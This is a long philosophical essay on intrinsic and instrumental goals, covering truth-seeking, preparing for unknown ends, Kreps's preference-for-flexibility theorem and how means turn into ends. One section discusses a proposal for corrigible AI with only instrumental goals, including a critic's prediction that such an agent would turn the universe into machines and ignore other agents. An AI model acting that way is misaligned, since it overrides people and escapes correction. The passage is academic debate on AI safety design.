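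That is Moore's strict idea of intrinsic value, and it doesn't apply to wanting something for its own sake. A man who loves jokes for their own sake may still enjoy the thousandth less than the first. Wrenn also tests the value of truth on truths that hardly anyone is curious about, which would be a strange way to test the value of music or friendship. The test is fair against Kvanvig, who claims that every truth has value, but it shows little about the truths that people do want for their own sake.

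Wrenn suspects that people in such cases value the satisfaction of having an answer, or relief from the irritation of wondering. Suppose a dying astronomer wonders whether there is life on a distant planet, and a friend offers her either the true answer or a false one that she would find more delightful and could never detect. If she wanted only satisfaction, she should take the false one. But many people would choose the truth, and they would seem to want it for itself.

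Wrenn could accept this, because he argues only that people's caring about truth for its own sake is poor evidence that truth is good in itself. They would probably care about it even if it weren't. Caring about truth may be good for them, or they may have come to value it, as they do other useful things, because it so often accompanies success. Or perhaps anyone who thinks of herself as having beliefs has to want them to be true, just as a chess player has to want checkmate while she is playing, though checkmate has no value in itself.

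### Williams on why truthfulness must be more than useful

In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), the English philosopher Bernard Williams drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the benefits of caring about truth. He imagined a small, simple society whose members share what they know. Because they are in different places at different times, each can tell the others things they couldn't see for themselves. This works only if they have two virtues, which Williams called Accuracy (taking trouble to get one's beliefs right) and Sincerity (saying what one believes).

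Everyone benefits if the others have these virtues, but each person may do better without them. Suppose ten people gather food together, each inspecting one patch of berries. On a common scale, a careful inspection takes 3 units of effort, and the resulting report gives each of the ten 1 unit of benefit. A careless guess takes no effort and is worth nothing. If all ten are careful, each gets 10 − 3 = 7. If one guesses while the other nine are careful, he gets 9. So anyone who values accuracy only for what it brings him will guess, and if they all reason this way, they all get nothing.

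Williams concluded that truthfulness can serve its purpose only if people value it for itself, because each of them could know that their society needs it and still guess. They also have to be able to make sense of it as something good, by connecting it with other things they care about, such as trust and self-respect. Williams thought that if people need to treat something as good in itself, and can do so coherently, then it *is* good in itself.

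Self-interest works less well as a reason to tell the truth when others can't check what is said. Even selfish people often tell the truth if others would catch them lying and stop trusting them, so one might doubt that people need to value truth for its own sake. But the most useful reports are often about things that nobody else has seen. A scout, for example, isn't much use if he is careful only when someone might catch him out.

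It is more doubtful whether something is good just because we need to treat it as good. Wrenn uses much the same fact, that caring about truth benefits us, to explain why truth would *seem* good in itself even if it weren't. This disagreement matters a great deal for the theory of value but less for a theory of goals, because Williams and Wrenn can agree that people want the truth for its own sake and are often better off for it. Williams also doesn't have to say that the number of motes of dust matters, since a person can care deeply about not deceiving herself or anyone else without ever wondering about it.

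### An intrinsic goal, an extrinsic one or both?

Many people seek truth both for its own sake and as a means to other goals. A doctor can want to understand a disease because it puzzles her and because she wants to cure it. If Williams is right, these motives are connected, since truthfulness is most useful to a society whose members value it for more than its usefulness.

In *Why Truth?*, Yudkowsky separates three motives for seeking truth and observes that they lead people to different questions. Someone who seeks truth out of duty will start with whatever her ideals make important. Someone who seeks it because it is useful will start with the questions whose answers are most likely to change a choice that matters, and someone who is curious will start with whatever intrigues her. Duty might lead Kate to check a rumour before repeating it, usefulness to find out what politicians do all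 day, and curiosity to read about dinosaurs.

Duty and curiosity are both ways of valuing truth for itself, but Yudkowsky is more wary of duty. People who think of reasoning as a matter of propriety may reach a wrong answer and protest that they followed the rules, instead of learning from the mistake. People who seek truth because it is useful have an outside check on their reasoning. If an aeroplane falls out of the sky, its designer has probably made a mistake, however properly she reasoned. Curiosity provides no such check, and a curious person may not verify an answer once the mystery has gone. False answers can also satisfy curiosity, as stories about gods and heroes did for thousands of years. Yudkowsky thinks all three motives are necessary, but calls curiosity the most fundamental.

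Williams's foragers would probably rank duty above curiosity, because somebody has to keep inspecting the same patch of berries long after it stops being interesting. But curiosity can help when a person sees no practical reason to look. A traveller who is certain that her train leaves at nine sees no need to read the departure board. If she reads it anyway, curious about where the other trains are going, she may discover that hers leaves at half past eight.

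## Can an agent act rationally before its long-term ends are settled?

A person who hasn't decided what she wants from life still has to decide what to do this year. She can choose qualities to acquire instead of working backwards from a distant end. *On Terminal Goals and Virtue Ethics*, a 2014 post on the discussion site LessWrong, describes one writer who had done this since the age of twelve. The writer picked qualities such as reacting well under pressure, so as to be ready if friends or family were ever in danger. Working backwards suited the writer badly, and when friends asked about terminal goals, the writer would stammer something and then go off to try to come up with some.

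One reader restated this in terms of decision theory. People only partly know their own utility functions, so they can't be sure which goals they will have later, but they know some ways to get better at pursuing a broad range of goals. The reader thought that virtues are the qualities people build up in this way, and had helped a friend who was a sponger move heavy furniture to stay in the habit of helping present and future friends. Another reader compared virtue to lifting weights, which doesn't put out fires but helps a firefighter who has to break through a wall.

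These readers give the central idea, but they don't say when a person should commit herself to one end instead, or why she should care about goals she doesn't yet have. No single author states the full argument, so we have to assemble it from several.

### The argument in premises

Schmidtz's undecided teenager, Kate, is a convenient example.

1. Kate has to act now, and her long-term ends are unknown to her or not yet formed.
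2. She wants her later life to go well by the standards of whatever ends she comes to have.
3. Some extrinsic goals would help with most of those ends, when she weights each end by how likely she is to have it.
4. On average, pursuing these goals now would do more for her later life than committing herself to one end or drifting.
5. An agent has most reason to do what will, on average, best serve what she wants.

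Therefore Kate has most reason to pursue the generalisable goals now, before she has chosen a long-term end.

The example includes her wish that her later life go well because a chain of reasons has to end in something wanted for itself. Whether general preparation does better than committing or drifting depends on the numbers.

### A worked example

Suppose Kate is equally likely to end up wanting to be a surgeon, a composer or a politician. Specialising in one of these now is worth 9 to her if she turns out to want that career and 0 if she doesn't. Preparing more generally, by learning to write clearly and use statistics, staying healthy and saving some money, is worth 5 whichever career she wants. Doing neither is worth 1.

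| | Surgeon | Composer | Politician | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Specialise in medicine** | 9 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **Specialise in music** | 0 | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| **Specialise in politics** | 0 | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| **Prepare generally** | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Drift** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

General preparation has the highest average, although it is never the best choice for the end she turns out to have. If she becomes a composer, she will be right that she should have started on harmony at seventeen. But at seventeen she didn't know she would become a composer, and two of the three specialisations would have left her with nothing.

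If *p* is the probability that she will want to be a surgeon, specialising in medicine is worth 9*p*. This is more than 5 when *p* is more than 5/9, or about 56 per cent. A girl who is 70 per cent sure she will want to be a surgeon should therefore specialise now, since that is worth 6.3 to her.

The answer depends on the numbers. If general preparation were worth only 2 for each career, Kate would do better to pick one at random and specialise in it. But if she were considering ten equally likely careers instead of three, specialising in one would be worth only 0.9 on average, so even general preparation worth 2 would be better. The case for preparing generally therefore gets stronger as she becomes less sure what she will want, provided that she can find something useful for all the careers she might choose.

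The zeros in the table also depend on her being unable to change course. Suppose instead that she will know what she wants after a year. If she spends that year on general preparation and then specialises, her late start reduces the 9 to 7. If she specialises at once and has guessed wrong, she can switch after a year and still get 6. Specialising at once is then worth (9 + 6 + 6) / 3, which is also 7, so general preparation has no advantage. General preparation matters most when commitments are hard to undo, as with the army scholarship that ties a student to years of service.

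### Where do the weights come from?

A critic might object that Kate has invented her probabilities, because if she doesn't know what she will want, she can't know that each career has one chance in three.

General preparation is worth 5 whatever happens, so she doesn't need exact probabilities. She only has to judge whether the most likely career has a probability above 5/9. If she can't judge even that, she might be cautious and choose by the worst result, which is 5 for general preparation, 1 for drifting and 0 for specialising.

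The payoffs are harder to defend. By putting a 9 under both "surgeon" and "composer", we assume that success would matter equally to two possible Kates with different tastes. Suppose music would matter three times as much to Kate the composer as medicine would to Kate the surgeon. We then have to triple every number in the composer's column. Specialising in music is now worth 9 on average, while general preparation is worth (5 + 15 + 5) / 3, or about 8.3, so specialising in music ranks higher even though Kate is no more likely to become a composer. With the original payoffs, raising the probability of her becoming a composer from 1/3 to 3/5 would have changed the ranking in the same way.

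### Kreps's theorem

The economist David Kreps studied a general form of this difficulty in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979). He examined how people choose between menus, or sets of options from which they will later pick one. Ahn and Sarver, who extended his work, give the example of someone who doesn't know whether she will want steak or salad for dinner, and so prefers to keep both available.

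If she already knew her taste, she would value a menu by the best thing on it. Adding salad to a menu with steak would make no difference to her if she preferred steak. Kreps wanted to allow for people who value a menu with both dishes more than a menu with either one alone. He took a finite set of options and assumed that the person can rank all the menus consistently. He then added two axioms:

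- A menu is at least as good as any smaller menu it contains.
- If adding some options to a menu doesn't improve it, then adding them to a larger menu that contains the original one doesn't improve that either.

For example, if a burger adds nothing to a menu that already has steak, it adds nothing to a menu that has steak and salad. In symbols, where A, B and C are menus, ≽ means "is at least as good as" and ~ means "is exactly as good as":

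If A contains B, then A ≽ B.

If A ~ A ∪ B, then A ∪ C ~ A ∪ B ∪ C.

Kreps proved that a ranking of menus satisfies these conditions exactly when we can represent it by a formula of this kind:

V(A) = Σ max u(a, s)

Here *s* is a taste the person might have later, and u(a, s) is the value of option *a* to her if she has that taste. For each taste, we take the value of the best option on the menu, and then we add up these values. She chooses between menus as if she expected to learn her taste and then pick the option that suited it best.

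Anyone who follows the formula will satisfy the axioms. Adding options to a menu can't make its best option worse. And if adding the burger to a menu doesn't improve it, then whatever her taste turns out to be, something already on that menu is at least as good as the burger. That option will still be there on a longer menu, so the burger won't improve the longer menu either. The harder part of the proof is deriving a set of possible tastes from the axioms. Kreps constructed these tastes from the ranking of menus, so he did not have to assume them at the start.

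This supports the idea that someone can choose consistently now without a settled ranking of her final options, but it doesn't show that everyone ought to prefer larger menus. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he wanted fewer options, and dieters keep cake out of the house. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, allow for people who sometimes prefer to limit their later choices.

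Kreps's formula contains no probabilities. We can put some in by treating each u(a, s) as the probability of a taste multiplied by the value of the option to someone with that taste, but there are many ways to do this. Suppose that a woman values a menu with only steak at 3, a menu with only salad at 3, and a menu with both at 6. Both rows of this table fit her choices:

| | Chance of wanting steak | Value of steak if she wants it | Chance of wanting salad | Value of salad if she wants it |
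|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal chances** | 1/2 | 6 | 1/2 | 6 |
| **Salad more likely** | 1/4 | 12 | 3/4 | 4 |

Steak and salad each contribute 3 in both rows, counting a dish she doesn't want as worth 0. We can't tell from her choices between menus whether she thinks the two tastes are equally likely, or thinks she will rarely want steak but will want it very much when she does. Similarly, if Kate keeps up her music, we can't infer that she thinks she will probably become a composer.

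Economists have since looked for further evidence that would separate the two. In Kreps's model, even the set of possible tastes isn't unique, but Dekel and his colleagues show that it becomes essentially unique if the menus contain lotteries instead of definite options. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, lets a person's choice between menus depend on objective facts about the world, and uses this to work out her beliefs. Ahn and Sarver also use the choices people later make from their menus. If a person correctly anticipates those later choices, then they and her choices between menus together determine both the probabilities of her tastes and the strength of her desires. This is little help to Kate in choosing her first career, because she will probably do that only once, whereas she can order dinner many times.

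However, she may not need to separate them, because her decision depends only on their product, which is the weight to give to composing. She can estimate this weight directly, or look for a plan that does well across a broad range of weights.

Gorno and Natenzon, in *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility*, show that any preference for larger menus also fits an extreme pessimist, who expects her future taste to turn out as inconveniently as possible. An agent can therefore value keeping her options open without trying to maximise an average, and people who disagree about how to handle uncertainty can agree that extra options are worth having.

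But Kreps's first axiom ranks one menu above another only if the first contains everything on the second. Kate's general preparation doesn't contain everything that medical training offers, because it won't make her as good a surgeon. The axiom supports keeping an option open when that requires no sacrifice, as when she sits an exam she is already ready for. When she has to give up one possibility to keep others, she still needs weights.

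### Does Kate discover her ends or form them?

Kreps's tastes can easily be read as facts we have yet to discover, like tomorrow's weather. The economist Robin Hanson defends this picture in *Aspiration*, an episode of Minds Almost Meeting, the podcast he presents with Agnes Callard. He imagines someone who thinks he hates mushrooms but enjoys a lasagne that turns out to contain a few, then enjoys a mushroom sauce, and finally has to admit that he likes mushrooms. He would have liked them twelve years earlier if he had tried them. In the terms of decision theory, he has learned which possible world he is in, and what he values in each world hasn't changed.

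Callard thinks that people can also come to value something new for its own sake through a rational process that extends over time, which she calls aspiration. It differs from ambition, in which a person pursues a difficult goal whose value she already appreciates, and from what Callard calls self-cultivation, as when a man tries to enjoy exercise because he already wants to be healthy. Her example is someone who senses that classical music has value but can't yet hear it. This person works at noticing what is good in the music, rather than just putting on a record and waiting to see what happens.

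Hanson suggests that we merely discover what we liked all along. Callard replies that we could say the same about geometry. When a pupil learns how to double the area of a square, we could say she has discovered that she was always the sort of person who would accept the proof. It is more natural to say that she has learned something and had to do something to learn it.

Hanson's description fits mushrooms, but Callard's seems better for music or a profession, where what a person comes to value depends a good deal on what she has practised. This is a problem for the worked example, which assumed that Kate's chance of wanting to be a surgeon was 1/3 whatever she did. Suppose a few years of medical training would raise it to 2/3, because people often come to care about what they are trained to do. Specialising in medicine is then worth 6, more than the 5 from general preparation. If the same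 is true of music and politics, she should start specialising in any one of the three.

That may be good advice in some cases, but it also shows that the premise about her later life is too simple. If she wanted only to achieve whatever ends she came to have, she should gladly take a pill that made her want only to collect bottle tops. She would be wise to refuse, and her reason must be that she also cares which ends she acquires. The premise should therefore say that she wants to have ends worth having and to be able to pursue them.

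If Callard is right, general preparation isn't enough to give Kate such ends either. Callard distinguishes aspiration from openness, which she says demands much less. Kate could spend years improving her writing and saving money without coming to love anything. So her preparation should include trying some things seriously, for long enough to find out what other people see in them. Callard also warns that a determined person can work hard at learning to value something, or someone, and still fail.

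### Schmidtz on choosing ends

Schmidtz thinks Kate can choose an end rationally, even though reasoning is supposed to be about means, because one of the things people want is to have ends. He calls this sort of want a *maieutic* end, meaning one that a person achieves by coming to have other ends. The word comes from the Greek for midwifery and is also used for Socrates's way of helping pupils give birth to their own ideas. One of Kate's maieutic ends as a teenager was to settle on a career, which she achieved by deciding to become a surgeon.

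Schmidtz argues that this doesn't make surgery a mere means to having a career, because Kate's reason for choosing an end can differ from her later reason for pursuing it. A student who can't decide between subjects might choose philosophy because she expects to find it worth studying for itself. Once she does, she no longer studies it in order to have a subject. Schmidtz compares this change to chasing a car that has rolled down a hill after its brake failed. Once the owner catches the car, he still values it but stops chasing it. Likewise, Kate still values having a career but no longer has to look for one.

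It may be simpler to describe some of these choices as making a general intention more specific. In *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, Sylvan considers a diner who wants something light and vegetarian. The only such dish is a salad, which sounds nice, so the diner decides to have it and wants it for its own sake, without needing to think of it as a means to anything. Kate's decision could be like this if she already had a rough idea of the work she wanted, such as something scientific that helped people. If she had no idea at all, Schmidtz's account fits better.

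On his account, Kate's various maieutic ends, such as finding a career and a husband, all belong to the larger end of finding things to live for. He uses this larger end to compare the ends she might choose. An end should suit her talents, so she has reason to prefer surgery to jazz guitar if her friends can't bear her playing. It should be hard enough to absorb her, since nobody would build model ships if they took only a moment to assemble. But it shouldn't overwhelm her, and so coaching a children's football team may give a person more to live for than trying to end world hunger, though ending world hunger is more important.

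Schmidtz gives the example of Bob, who wants to be high on drugs and regards this as good in itself. Schmidtz says that Bob still has reason to reject this goal, because being high would damage his ability to pursue goals in general and to care about them. He would have less to live for partly because he would have "less to live with". General capacities therefore help Kate achieve the ends she comes to have, and they also give her a reason to reject a possible end now if it would destroy them.

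The same reasoning helps with the problem of growing to love whatever one picks. Schmidtz describes a chess grandmaster who is perfectly satisfied with a life of chess, but who finds chess so important partly because he is losing the ability to find anything else important. If he had chosen differently, he might have been capable of more satisfaction, and if he ever tires of chess he will have nothing. Schmidtz is cautious about judging real people like this, and mentions the mathematician Paul Erdős, who had no wife, job or home but lived to be 83 and published about 1,500 papers. So Kate's coming to love medicine isn't enough to recommend it, though it does count in its favour.

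### Is finding good ends itself a fixed end?

If Kate is always trying to find things to live for, one might say that she had a fixed long-term end from the beginning. Schmidtz accepts that finding things to live for could be a final end, even one she never chose. But he thinks it differs from her other ends. It leads her to make choices, but it doesn't guide them the way her decision to be a surgeon does. He compares it to happiness. A student who says she wants to be a philosopher seems to have something to live for, but one who says that all she wants is to be happy still seems to need to find it.

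This is mostly right, but the case of Bob shows that the wish to find good ends gives some guidance, since it is a reason not to ruin one's mind. A fixed long-term end is also supposed to rank medicine above music, and this wish can't do that. The argument supports only the claim that an agent can act rationally before it has settled on any *specific* long-term end, because an agent that cared about nothing at all would have no reason to prepare.

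In his lecture *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, Harry Frankfurt (2005) argues that someone who tried to suspend everything she cared about and take up a neutral position could not even begin to work out what to care about. Schmidtz agrees that we need a fairly stable starting point, but he compares it to a launching pad, which we may later leave behind as we do childhood.

He even tries to show that nothing in a person's system of ends has to remain simply given. People start with an instinct to survive. Finding things to live for strengthens their will to survive, so they have reason to look for them. Once they find some, survival becomes a means to those things, and they no longer want it just by instinct. This is circular, but unlike the bridle-maker, Kate comes to want something in the circle, surgery, for its own sake. The circle gives her a reason to have acquired that want.

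### When should preparation stop?

Money Kate never spends and skills she never uses will have done little for her later life. The writer David MacIver (2025) gives a mild example of this problem. He has anecdotes he would like to share but no occasion to tell them, and he calls them "means without an end". An eternal student might be in the same position with everything she has learned.

In the worked example, Kate should specialise in medicine once it is more than 5/9 likely to be what she wants. But she may be someone who keeps preparing even then. If the probability that she will never use her preparation is *q*, preparing is worth 5(1 − *q*) instead of 5. When *q* is more than 2/5, this falls below 3, and she would do better to specialise at random now, if that would get her to act.

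Kate may also wait for years without any career becoming clearly the best. Schmidtz says that people sometimes talk as if they were looking for Mr Right, when they need to just pick. He compares Kate to Bob, who needs a car and can't decide between several. Even if no car is clearly better than the rest, at some point buying one is clearly better than having none. Similarly, Kate can rationally pick a career without a decisive reason to prefer it to the others, and hope to grow into it. She is less likely to regret this if she has first ruled out careers that would suit her badly.

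Still, an agent may have reason not to rush to settle her ends. *Review Essay on The Reasons of Love* (Moran, 2007), which discusses Frankfurt's book, defends ambivalence. Two desires can conflict even though both are for something worth having. A person who can't bear the conflict may give up one of them too soon, when she might have found a way to satisfy both if she had lived with it for a while. Kate, for example, might find that she can be a surgeon and also play in a quartet.

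### Could an agent have only instrumental goals?

If general preparation can go so far without a specific end, does an agent need ends of its own at all? Wentworth and Lorell (2025) raise this question about artificial intelligence in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals*. They start with someone whose only goal is to bake one chocolate cake. He doesn't mind if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done, but he can't be as careless when he goes out to buy the cocoa powder he needs. If he smashes the eggs in his rush to the shop, he will have cocoa but no cake. An instrumental goal therefore comes with unstated limits, because the agent mustn't pursue it in ways that spoil its other means.

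Now imagine he is a chef who cares only about the long-term success of a restaurant. He doesn't know what customers will order tomorrow, so while baking today's cake he tries not to waste ingredients or damage tools that future dishes might need. He puts the eggs back where the other chefs will find them. Clean plates and counter space are useful for nearly every dish, but he doesn't hoard them, because the other chefs' dishes matter to him as much as his own.

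Kate is in much the same position as the chef, who has to prepare for orders he can't predict. She too should avoid damage as well as collect useful things. Staying out of prison and avoiding quarrels with the people she knows will help with most of the lives she might lead.

Wentworth and Lorell then ask whether the chef's terminal goal is necessary. They imagine an AI system that has no terminal goals and only tries not to interfere with the subgoals that most agents share. They suggest that such a system would be *corrigible*, meaning roughly that it would let people understand and correct it and would not work against them. It would also be safer than one that pursued a terminal goal at everyone else's expense.

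Max Harms, a critic of the proposal, pointed out that the chefs cooperate because they all want the restaurant to succeed. He predicted that an agent with only widely useful goals would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots, and saw no reason why it should respect agents who wanted something else. The reply was that the limits on the agent's subgoals would allow this only if it didn't interfere with most other goals. Harms found this helpful but doubted that it would work in practice, because strict limits tend to be either easy to get round or so tight that the agent can hardly act. An agent with no terminal goals may have nobody to ask when its limits keep it from acting, whereas a corrigible agent can ask the person it works for.

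To decide which subgoals to protect, an agent also has to decide whose goals count. A chef who keeps the kitchen convenient for other chefs does very little for the cockroaches in it. One reader described a camping trip on which a friend played loud dance music at night. The others thought this was harmless because there were no other people within hundreds of metres, but the reader was thinking of the squirrels and pigeons asleep in the trees.

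These limits also concern how an agent should act, but they don't give it a reason to do anything. If the chef stopped caring about the restaurant, its customers and everything else, he would have no reason to keep the counters clean. The same problem would affect an artificial mind whose goals formed only circles, which one reader suggested building. If it did A for the sake of B and B for the sake of A, it would have no reason to do either unless it also wanted one of them for its own sake. Another reader concluded, it seems correctly, that the proposal probably doesn't let designers leave an agent's final goals blank but may let them specify those goals much less precisely.

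### Is a life of preparation empty?

Frankfurt considers a human being who wants each thing only in order to get another. He grants that this "could certainly keep a person busy", but says that it could not fully satisfy her, because she would never feel that she had genuinely achieved anything. He thinks that we need final ends and get them from what we love. In the book Moran reviews, Frankfurt adds that if everything we aim at is "always preliminary or a preparation", our actions will seem empty to us and we will lose interest in them.

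Moran shows that "final end" can mean either anything a person wants for its own sake, such as a game of tennis, or a purpose that shapes her whole life. Frankfurt's argument about preparation shows at most that people need things they want for their own sake. Moran says that Frankfurt would need a separate argument to show that they also need a purpose of the larger kind, and he doubts that the lives we admire usually have one. An activity can also be satisfying without ever being finished, as raising children and making music can be.

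Frankfurt also has a theory of why final ends are useful, and it makes a life of nothing but means hard even to describe. MacIver summarises the theory as saying that we take on final ends to avoid being bored. In a passage that Schmidtz quotes from *On the Usefulness of Final Ends*, Frankfurt compares a life in which a person brings about a great benefit just by pressing a button with one in which she pursues something less valuable that requires complex and varied activity. He thinks the second life would be more meaningful. Elsewhere he concludes that useful activity always has some intrinsic value too, because it gives us something to do. Moran replies that if this is so, nobody who has useful things to do could have no final ends. Such a person's life might still be empty, but for some other reason.

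So Frankfurt's argument gives Kate good reason to have some things in her life now that she wants for their own sake, such as her friends or her guitar, but no reason to settle on a long-term end before she is ready. He might worry more if she put off everything she enjoyed until she felt her real life had begun.

A related objection is that Kate would be a drudge. Hannah Arendt, whom Sylvan quotes, thought that a society which judged everything by its usefulness would end in "meaninglessness", and for Brixel, anything Kate does merely as a means makes her a little less free. These are reasons to count what preparation is like as well as what it leads to, which the worked example didn't do. If general preparation were so tedious that it lowered her total by 3, it would be worth only 2, and she would do better to specialise in something she didn't mind.

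Enjoyment can make specialising the better choice. If Kate loves practising the cello, and the pleasure is worth 3 to her, specialising in music is worth 6 on average, while general preparation is still worth 5. She should practise the cello, even though she is no more likely than before to become a musician.

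## Do goals adopted as means turn into ends?

If someone pursues a means for years, she may come to want it for itself. Kate might start saving money without knowing what she will use it for, and find at forty that she would rather keep it than buy anything with it. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* (1863) that people come to want most of the major goals of human life in this way, including money, power and fame.

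### Mill on money and virtue

Mill says that money is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles. People want it for what it will buy. But they come to associate it with the things it buys, and in some people the wish to have money becomes stronger than the wish to use it, and keeps growing while their other wants fade. Power and fame give some pleasure from the start, but Mill thinks they attract people most strongly because they help immensely in getting everything else a person wants.

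This is a problem for generalisable goals, because if association turns means into ends, the means that serve the most ends should be the most likely to become ends themselves. A surgeon associates her scalpels only with surgery, but she associates money with her house, her holidays and her children's schooling, so she should be more likely to come to value money for its own sake. The goals that Kate can most sensibly pursue before she knows her ends may therefore be the most likely to replace those ends.

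Mill was defending the view that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end. His opponents pointed out that people also want virtue for itself. He agreed, but said that they want it as a part of their happiness, just as others want music. In *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore objected that this was in "naked and glaring contradiction" with Mill's main argument. Mill had defined happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain, and Moore asked how actual coins could be part of that. This is a good objection to Mill's theory of happiness, but it doesn't affect his psychology, because a miser can want his coins for themselves whether or not they are part of his happiness.

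Mill also noticed that people keep doing some things out of habit after they have stopped wanting them. So when someone continues with a means after its purpose has gone, we can't tell from that alone whether it has become an end. For example, a man who gave up sailing years ago may still tap the barometer every morning. If it broke and he bought another, he probably wanted to know the air pressure even though he no longer had any use for it, but if he didn't bother to replace it, the tapping was probably just a habit.

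Mill thought habit was useful, because a person who does right only when she enjoys it can't be relied on by others or by herself. But he considered the habit of doing right a means to good and not good in itself.

### Allport and the banker who misses the sea

The best-known name for this kind of change is functional autonomy, which the American psychologist Gordon Allport gave it in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937). A motive is functionally autonomous if it grew out of an earlier one but no longer depends on it, as a full-grown tree no longer depends on its seed. Allport was arguing against Sigmund Freud and William McDougall, who traced adults' motives to a few basic instincts.

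Most of his examples come from ordinary life. A man goes to sea to earn a living, becomes a wealthy banker and still longs for the sea. A student takes a course because it meets at a convenient hour, and becomes absorbed in the subject for life. A workman who once needed high standards to keep his job can't bring himself to do slipshod work, even when it would pay better. A woman looks after a child she didn't want because she fears what the neighbours will say. She comes to love him, and stands by him when he grows up to be a criminal.

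Some of these cases have another explanation. The sailor may have loved the sea from his first day on it, in which case his need for wages only led him to something he would have liked anyway, as eating lasagne led Hanson's imaginary diner to discover mushrooms. The mother is a more convincing example because she at first disliked what she later loved.

Allport also cited experiments on animals. Rats that had learned a habit when hungry often repeated it when full. Other rats kept taking a long path to their goal for a time after they had learned a shorter one. One researcher irritated rats' ears with collodion, a sticky solution. A month after the experiment began, the irritation had gone, but the rats were still cleaning their ears unusually often. These results fit Mill's account of habit at least as well as they fit Allport's theory, because a rat may keep taking the long path out of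 habit without being fond of it.

McDougall objected that if practice turned means into ends, people should care most about the skills they had practised most, yet hardly anyone is passionate about getting dressed. In response, Allport amended his theory to say that only skills people are still perfecting can motivate them. A learner is eager to drive a car, but once she can do it without thinking, she drives only to get somewhere. Art and science can keep motivating people because nobody ever perfects them.

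The amended theory fits truth-seeking well, since the answer to one question often raises another. It fits some of Allport's own examples less well, because the banker who misses the sea isn't trying to perfect anything, and presumably the mother isn't either.

### Are goals like genes?

Mill and Allport assume that we can tell an end from a means, even if one can turn into the other. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, thinks this distinction is partly confused. In an online discussion, he imagined trying to divide genes, from the point of view of evolution, into "instrumental" genes, which help an organism reproduce, and "terminal" genes, which the organism passes on for their own sake.

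The genes for chlorophyll, the green pigment plants use to capture light, seldom change. They evolved early, and many later genes depend on them, so they are hard to replace without breaking something else. If we called them terminal, we would correctly predict that a plant's other genes will evolve in ways that help to pass them on, even though no genes are terminal.

Ngo thinks human values develop in much the same way. A child starts with a few vague values and finds strategies for serving them. These strategies become fixed, and the child then finds further strategies for serving the fixed ones. On this view, we can describe a person's goals by which ones have power over others and how easily the person could replace each one. We don't need to class some goals as terminal and others as not.

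One reader replied that, unlike terminal goals, instrumental goals depend on beliefs, as the brother's wish to give penicillin did. Someone who eats spinach only for his health may stop wanting it when he learns that it isn't healthy, but if he likes chocolate for its taste, that doesn't depend on a belief about health.

This reply seems right, and it shows that being hard to replace is different from being wanted for itself. A woman may find it hard to replace her bank account because her salary, rent and pension all go through it, but she doesn't want the account for its own sake. She could give up chocolate without disturbing the rest of her life, yet she enjoys it for itself. Ngo's comparison explains why some goals last, but not why people want them.

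Goals adopted as means often don't become ends. Another reader pointed out that many people never grow to love their jobs, however long they do them and however much else in their lives depends on the wages. Many ends also didn't start as means. People love some things the first time they try them, without any particular purpose in trying them.

Ngo was also making a claim about how to live. He thought that people develop their values while gathering resources, and that they can end up with richer goals that still satisfy the original ones. He contrasted this with a view he associated with Bostrom, in which an agent first gathers resources and later uses them for what it valued all along.

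A critic asked why we should welcome this change. He imagined a small research charity that grows into a huge corporation and acquires new goals, such as profit, good publicity and beating its rivals. If the founders could press a button that let the organisation grow just as large and then spend everything on its original purpose, he thought they should press it. By the founders' own standards, he is surely right.

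Ngo answered a related objection by saying he assumed that nobody can create a new goal without making it terminal in some sense, just as a company can't hire people without giving them some influence over its culture. If so, the founders' button can't exist. This assumption seems false for simple errands. A woman who goes to make coffee because she wants caffeine will happily have tea if the coffee machine is broken. The assumption is more plausible for raising a child or doing research, since people do these badly if they keep asking whether the work still serves some other purpose. People may have to accept some change in their values to do such work well.

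### Wanting to win for the sake of the struggle

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a change in the opposite direction in *Games: Agency as Art* (2020). In what he calls striving play, people adopt an end for the sake of the means, the reverse of what they do in ordinary life. A striving player tries to win because she wants the struggle, like Hardie's golfer, who doesn't feel that he has wasted the day if he loses. Nguyen contrasts this with achievement play, in which people play because they want to win.

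Nguyen's example of Twister shows why players can't just pretend to want to win. They put their hands and feet on coloured spots and try not to fall over. Falling over is the fun part, but only if they were really trying to stay up. So for a few minutes each player has to want to stay up, although none of them will care afterwards.

While the player is in the game, staying up is an intrinsic goal, though she adopted it for fun. Schmidtz's philosophy student also had a further reason for choosing her end, but she keeps it, whereas the player drops hers when the game is over.

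People can't always drop such ends. Nguyen calls it "value capture" when people adopt a simple measure and let it replace their richer values. For example, a man might buy a step counter to get fit and end up caring mainly about the number of steps. He may then walk round his kitchen instead of going swimming, which would do him more good but wouldn't add to his step count. Caring about the score in a game does less harm because the game soon ends.

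### What happens when people are rewarded for something they enjoy?

An end might also become a mere means. In 1973, the psychologists Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett tested this with 51 nursery-school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised some of the children a "Good Player" certificate for drawing some pictures. Others drew without being promised anything and got the same certificate as a surprise. The rest drew and got no certificate.

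One to two weeks later, the pens were back in the classroom and nobody mentioned certificates. The children who had drawn for a promised certificate now spent about 9 per cent of their free time drawing, compared with about 17 per cent for those who had received no certificate and 18 per cent for those who had received one as a surprise. So receiving a certificate didn't by itself make the children draw less. The experimenters explained the difference by suggesting that children who had drawn for a reward came to see drawing as something they did for rewards.

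This experiment comes close to applying the old test for an intrinsic goal, since it measures whether children still want to draw when drawing leads to nothing further. Psychologists call this measure "free choice", and they also ask people how interesting they found the activity. They usually use "intrinsic motivation" to mean doing something because it is enjoyable or interesting, which is narrower than wanting to do it for its own sake. For example, a man might keep a promise for its own sake without enjoying it.

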